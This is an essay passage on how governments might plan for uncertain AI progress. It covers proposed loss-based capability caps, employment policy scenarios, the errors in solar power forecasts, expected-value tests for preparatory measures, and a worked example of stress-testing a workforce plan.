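A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's private code at the time of GPT-3.5, or a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

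Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. Such a forecast would be useful for a limit, since a developer could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross it. This would reduce the problem of growth between tests, at least for pretraining.

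Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Scores on Epoch AI's similar index have recently risen by 14 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, reinforcement learning added about a year's progress that a limit on loss would have missed.

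Kaplan also warns that developers could game such a measure, and that a cap on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one can't be compared with a loss of 0.8 at another. A shared test text would help only if no developer trained on it.

An estimate from outside the two companies suggests how much a cap might achieve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). A cap would therefore slow progress by about half at most. A seven-month doubling time would lengthen to roughly 13 months, a marked slowdown but not a plateau. Ivanov isn't sure that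 the result applies to the leading closed models. Progress could also be faster than the historical figures suggest if a cap led developers to move effort into later training.

The proposal also lacks a way to enforce it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, where they could examine reinforcement learning and other sources of capability as well as loss, but they would need access to data that developers now redact.

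### Economic policies for three degrees of disruption

Developers use scenarios most openly when they write about jobs. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts policy ideas from economists and other experts by how severely AI might disrupt work. The company said the ideas deserved further study and did not commit to a forecast.

| Disruption | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
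| Modest | Training for workers, changes to the tax system |
| Moderate | Assistance for workers displaced by AI, taxes on compute |
| Faster | Sovereign wealth funds that give the public a share in AI, new sources of government revenue |

"Moderate" here refers to the effect on workers, not the capability of AI. Britain's "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" scenarios have equally capable AI, but the first would warrant little more than training and tax changes, while the second might justify measures from all three rows. A government using this list would have to track employment and wages as well as AI test scores.

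The measures also take different amounts of time to set up. A legislature can expand training fairly quickly, but a wealth fund may need years to build up enough money to help many people. If a government waited for clear signs of rapid disruption before creating the fund, it would probably have little to distribute when people needed it.

Anthropic's next proposal, *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (June 2026), put more emphasis on preparing institutions before disruption arrives. It also argued for sharing AI's gains broadly. The research institute Brookings described Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework, and noted that the framework was also organised around scenarios of economic impact.

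## Whether to plan on moderate progress

An organisation that studies several AI scenarios usually still has to write one budget. A ministry has to decide how many training places to provide and how much tax revenue to expect, and both depend on what it assumes about AI. It may be tempted to assume the middle of whichever set of scenarios it has read.

### The case for a moderate baseline

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought moderate progress was the most likely of the three scenarios, though not by much. Superforecasters thought slow progress was slightly more likely than moderate progress.

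But a baseline only needs to be close to what happens, so it doesn't have to be the most likely scenario. Suppose the three scenarios lie one step apart and each step of error does equal harm. With the economists' probabilities, a plan based on moderate progress is wrong by 0.53 steps on average, because it misses by one step if progress turns out slow (38.6%) or rapid (14%). A plan based on slow progress is wrong by 0.75 steps, and one based on rapid progress by 1.25. Moderate progress also has the smallest average error with the superforecasters' probabilities, although they rated it only second most likely. This is a good argument for planning on moderate progress as long as overestimating and underestimating progress do about equal harm.

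Limits on chips, power and money also count against assuming rapid progress. If spending on computing can't keep multiplying after about 2028, a plan for the early 2030s shouldn't assume that AI will still be improving at the pace of 2026. But these limits could cause a marked slowdown, or better methods could make up for them, so they don't specifically support planning on moderate progress. They are a stronger argument against assuming rapid adoption than against assuming rapid gains in capability. GO-Science notes that the compute, energy and infrastructure needed for widespread use could be a significant constraint in many futures, and even in its "Take-Off" scenario a shortage of compute limits adoption somewhat. A ministry can therefore expect very capable AI and still doubt that it will be widely available.

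The economists in the survey forecast growth close to its historical trend, partly because past technologies spread slowly. Some AI developers agree. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to become "really, really good" but to enter the economy more slowly, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

This supports moderate expectations about jobs and growth but gives little reassurance about security, because a single group of attackers with a capable model can do harm while most firms are still running pilot projects. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. They accept that practical obstacles also matter for attackers, but still advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for security, while policies on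 jobs can respond to economic data. A government could reasonably plan on moderate progress in its employment ministry and faster progress in its security agencies.

Plans built on separate baselines are hard to combine. If the treasury expects slow progress and the education ministry expects rapid progress, the treasury is counting on income tax from jobs that the education ministry no longer trains people for. A shared assumption prevents this and can help people coordinate. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about chips. The industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms worked to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to do the same.

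A shared baseline is risky because everyone who uses it also shares its errors. Moore's law held partly because the firms planning on it also made the chips, but health ministries can't keep AI progress moderate by planning for it. The need for comparable plans is a reason to share scenarios, but not necessarily to share the middle one. GO-Science, for example, wants its whole set of five scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" across government. Two departments could then compare how their plans would work in "Open Frontier" and in "Take-Off".

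### The case against it

The economists' probabilities imply a 52.6% chance that the moderate scenario will not be the best match in 2030. This matters little if a plan also works tolerably well in the neighbouring scenarios, but a great deal if it works only in the moderate one, as with a ten-year outsourcing contract priced on the assumption that people will still do half the work.

Forecasts of AI capability have also tended to underestimate progress. The record from 2025 and 2026 is short, but older evidence also shows underestimates. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment on forecasts of AI test scores that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran between 2021 and 2023. On tests such as MATH, a collection of competition problems, the actual scores were near the top of the range forecasters had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second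 year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

If forecasts keep missing in the same direction, a planner should move the baseline and not just widen the range around it. The correction should apply only to the kinds of forecasts that have missed this way. Forecasts of test scores have been too low, but forecasts of economic output have not, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

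### Central scenarios for solar power

Energy forecasters made a similar mistake for much longer. In 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy and publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*, projected 294 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2030, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* puts capacity at about 305 gigawatts by the end of 2016. Growth projected to take twenty years took about six, a pace ratio of more than three.

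According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency repeated the error by raising its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then assuming that annual installations would stay roughly flat. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts similarly started their forecasts from the latest time horizon but then assumed a slowdown.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland write in pv magazine that the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 largely got total energy demand right but greatly underestimated solar power. AI forecasts also show this split, between GDP and test scores. A forecast of a large total can stay accurate for years while one small part of it grows much faster than expected.

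The comparison fails in other ways. The IEA's central scenario assumed only the policies that governments had already announced, and governments kept announcing more. Between 2008 and 2016, China raised its 2020 solar target from 1.8 to 105 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*. Moderate AI scenarios also don't usually assume flat growth, and the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario is already exponential. Solar power is memorable because its growth lasted, but central scenarios can also be too fast. The IEA cut its growth outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter in a single year, in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*.

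### When the two errors cost different amounts

The argument that the middle is closest to every outcome depends on errors in both directions being equally harmful. Sarma and colleagues explain why underestimating progress might be worse. If AI advances much faster than a government planned for, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it advances more slowly, the government has paid too early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, but it can still use them.

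With the economists' probabilities, rapid progress becomes the better baseline if underestimating progress by one step does more than about six times as much harm as overestimating it by one step. With the 23% from LEAP's experts, the threshold is a little over three times as much harm.

Acting on a scenario of rapid progress that doesn't happen can also do harm. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. British and American hospitals have since struggled to find enough radiologists. A health service that had followed Hinton's advice would have made its shortage worse, and training new radiologists takes about a decade.

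Sarma and colleagues also note that hasty regulation can burden start-ups more than large companies, and that barriers to open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Nobody can count the research that a rule discouraged, so these harms are easier to overlook than a disaster that someone failed to prepare for. The argument from unequal harms can also justify almost any expense if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

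A planner can keep a moderate baseline and still judge each preparation for rapid progress separately. Preparing is worthwhile when:

probability of the scenario × loss avoided > cost of preparing

If the rapid scenario has a probability of 14%, the avoided loss must be more than about seven times the cost, because 1/0.14 is 7.1. At 23%, it must be more than about four times the cost. (The 23% may not be a true probability, given how LEAP worded its question, but it works as a higher estimate.)

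The table applies this to a hypothetical measure that costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if progress were rapid. Each later row differs from the first in one way.

| | Expected net gain at 14% | Expected net gain at 23% |
|---|---|---|
| The measure as described | $4.0 million | $13.0 million |
| It avoids only half the loss | −$3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| It also does $5 million of harm if progress isn't rapid | −$0.3 million | $9.2 million |
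| It also brings $5 million of benefits if progress isn't rapid | $8.3 million | $16.9 million |
| The planner waits for a reliable warning, then avoids half the loss | $5.6 million | $9.2 million |

At 14%, whether the measure is worthwhile depends on a fairly small side effect. Preparations that are useful anyway, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, are much easier to justify than those that do harm if progress is slower. It is also better to wait at 14%, whereas at 23% it is better to act at once. Waiting gives up half the benefit, but the planner spends the $10 million only if it's needed.

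The example leaves out a lot. No real warning is perfectly reliable. Several measures may each pass the test but prevent the same loss, so their benefits don't add up. The people who pay may not be the ones who benefit. A loss from which nobody could recover also differs in kind from a larger financial loss, and some planners would pay more than its expected value to avoid it. The formula doesn't determine how much more.

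### Planning for several scenarios at once

A planner can start with the plan and look for futures in which it fails, instead of choosing a baseline first. GO-Science recommends three exercises for this, and its guide *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) gives detailed steps for two of them, stress-testing and backcasting.

For a **stress test**, the organiser divides participants into groups and gives each group one scenario. Each group imagines that its scenario has happened and judges whether each proposed policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. It must explain its reasons and can't change the scenario to help the policy. The organiser then puts the verdicts in a table. Policies that work in every scenario can go ahead, and those that work only in some become contingency plans or go back for changes. A workshop takes about two hours, and a complicated policy may need several.

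**Backcasting** starts from a future the planner wants. Participants list how it differs from the present, then work backwards, asking what must happen before each change can occur. They mark each event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control. The result is a dated list of things to do and people to persuade.

The third exercise tests the plan against **shocks**. GO-Science divides these into failed policies, trends that stop, and unexpected events. Its example of a failed policy is a system of safety checks that breaks down because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose AI across all its uses.

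All three exercises show what might go wrong, but planners also need triggers for changing course. Sarma and colleagues suggest two, AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long wait for highly capable AI. Both need sharper definitions before anyone could use them, such as a success rate for the projects and an agreed way to measure how much research AI has automated.

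Sarma and colleagues also advise against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances. A capability trigger is therefore more useful if it starts a review in which named people must decide by a deadline.

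The trigger must also leave enough time to act. Suppose a ministry plans to act once AI can complete two-week projects, and needs new rules in force before AI can complete four-month ones, three doublings later. The ministry has 21 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, but 13 if it doubles every 131 days. A law that takes 18 months to pass would be ready in time only in the first case.

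### A workforce plan in three economies

A plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI shows how these methods can be used together. Suppose an American labour department is considering four measures from Anthropic's June economic policy framework (Anthropic, 2026). It tests them against the 2030 scenarios in Anthropic's September paper, *What will our economic future look like?*

In the "modest" scenario, AI makes the economy 1.6% larger than it would otherwise have been. In the middle scenario, "substantial", the gain is 8.3% and knowledge workers' wages stop rising. In the "extreme" scenario, the gain is 32.4%, but knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10% and unemployment exceeds its usual recession level. The verdicts in the table are illustrative, and participants in a real workshop might disagree with some of them.

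| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computer systems for unemployment insurance | Robust | Robust | Robust |
| Training grants tied to employers with vacancies | Robust | Modify: aim at jobs outside knowledge work | Modify: add long-term income support |
| Benefits that automatically last longer when unemployment is high | Redundant | Redundant | Modify: move towards a flat rate if unemployment persists |
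| Tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff | Robust | Robust | Modify: phase out |

The new computer systems are the easiest choice because faster systems would help in any recession, whatever caused it. During the pandemic, many states' systems couldn't cope with the number of claims and took months to deliver emergency benefits.

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI. But the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, and Anthropic's framework favours shorter programmes linked to particular employers. The tax credits could do harm in the extreme scenario, because if demand for human work fell permanently, they would tie people's incomes more closely to jobs that were disappearing.

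The automatic benefits look redundant in two of the three columns, but they cost little until unemployment rises. An automatic trigger also makes sense here because the government measures unemployment regularly and already knows what the response should be. The United States has had such a programme since 1970. Its triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions, so Anthropic suggests making the triggers uniform across the states.

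Unemployment is a poor trigger for the rest of the plan, however. Anthropic's framework has three levels of response, for unemployment of about 5%, of about 10% and above historical peaks. Typical answers to Anthropic's survey of nearly 11,000 Americans about AI implied an economy close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment at only about 5%. A department that watched unemployment alone would stay at the first level while economic growth doubled and the workers' share of output fell from about 60% to 56%. It therefore needs a second trigger for reviewing the training grants, such as a sustained fall in that share or in knowledge workers' wages. The June framework likewise recommends monitoring wages, underemployment and labour's share of income.

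Backcasting shows which measures can't wait for either trigger. Suppose the department wants to ensure that every state can pay a new claim within two weeks by 2030. The states would have to test their systems in 2029, build them in 2028 and sign contracts in 2027, so Congress would have to provide the money before 2027. The department controls the technical standards, has some influence over the states, and can only try to persuade Congress. If it waited for mass unemployment before asking for the money, the systems would arrive about three years late.

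The last step is to test the plans against shocks. The retraining might fail because AI takes over the new jobs as well. Investment in AI might collapse, as it does in the British "Slow Burn" scenario, and put people out of work even though AI had stopped improving quickly. Or robots might advance much faster than expected and threaten the manual jobs that the training grants are meant to fill. Anthropic's economic model doesn't cover the third shock because it leaves out highly capable robots. The insurance computer systems would be useful after all three shocks, but the first and third would undermine the training grants. The department could therefore commit to the computer systems now and fund the training in yearly rounds, so that it can change which occupations it trains people for as the evidence comes in.
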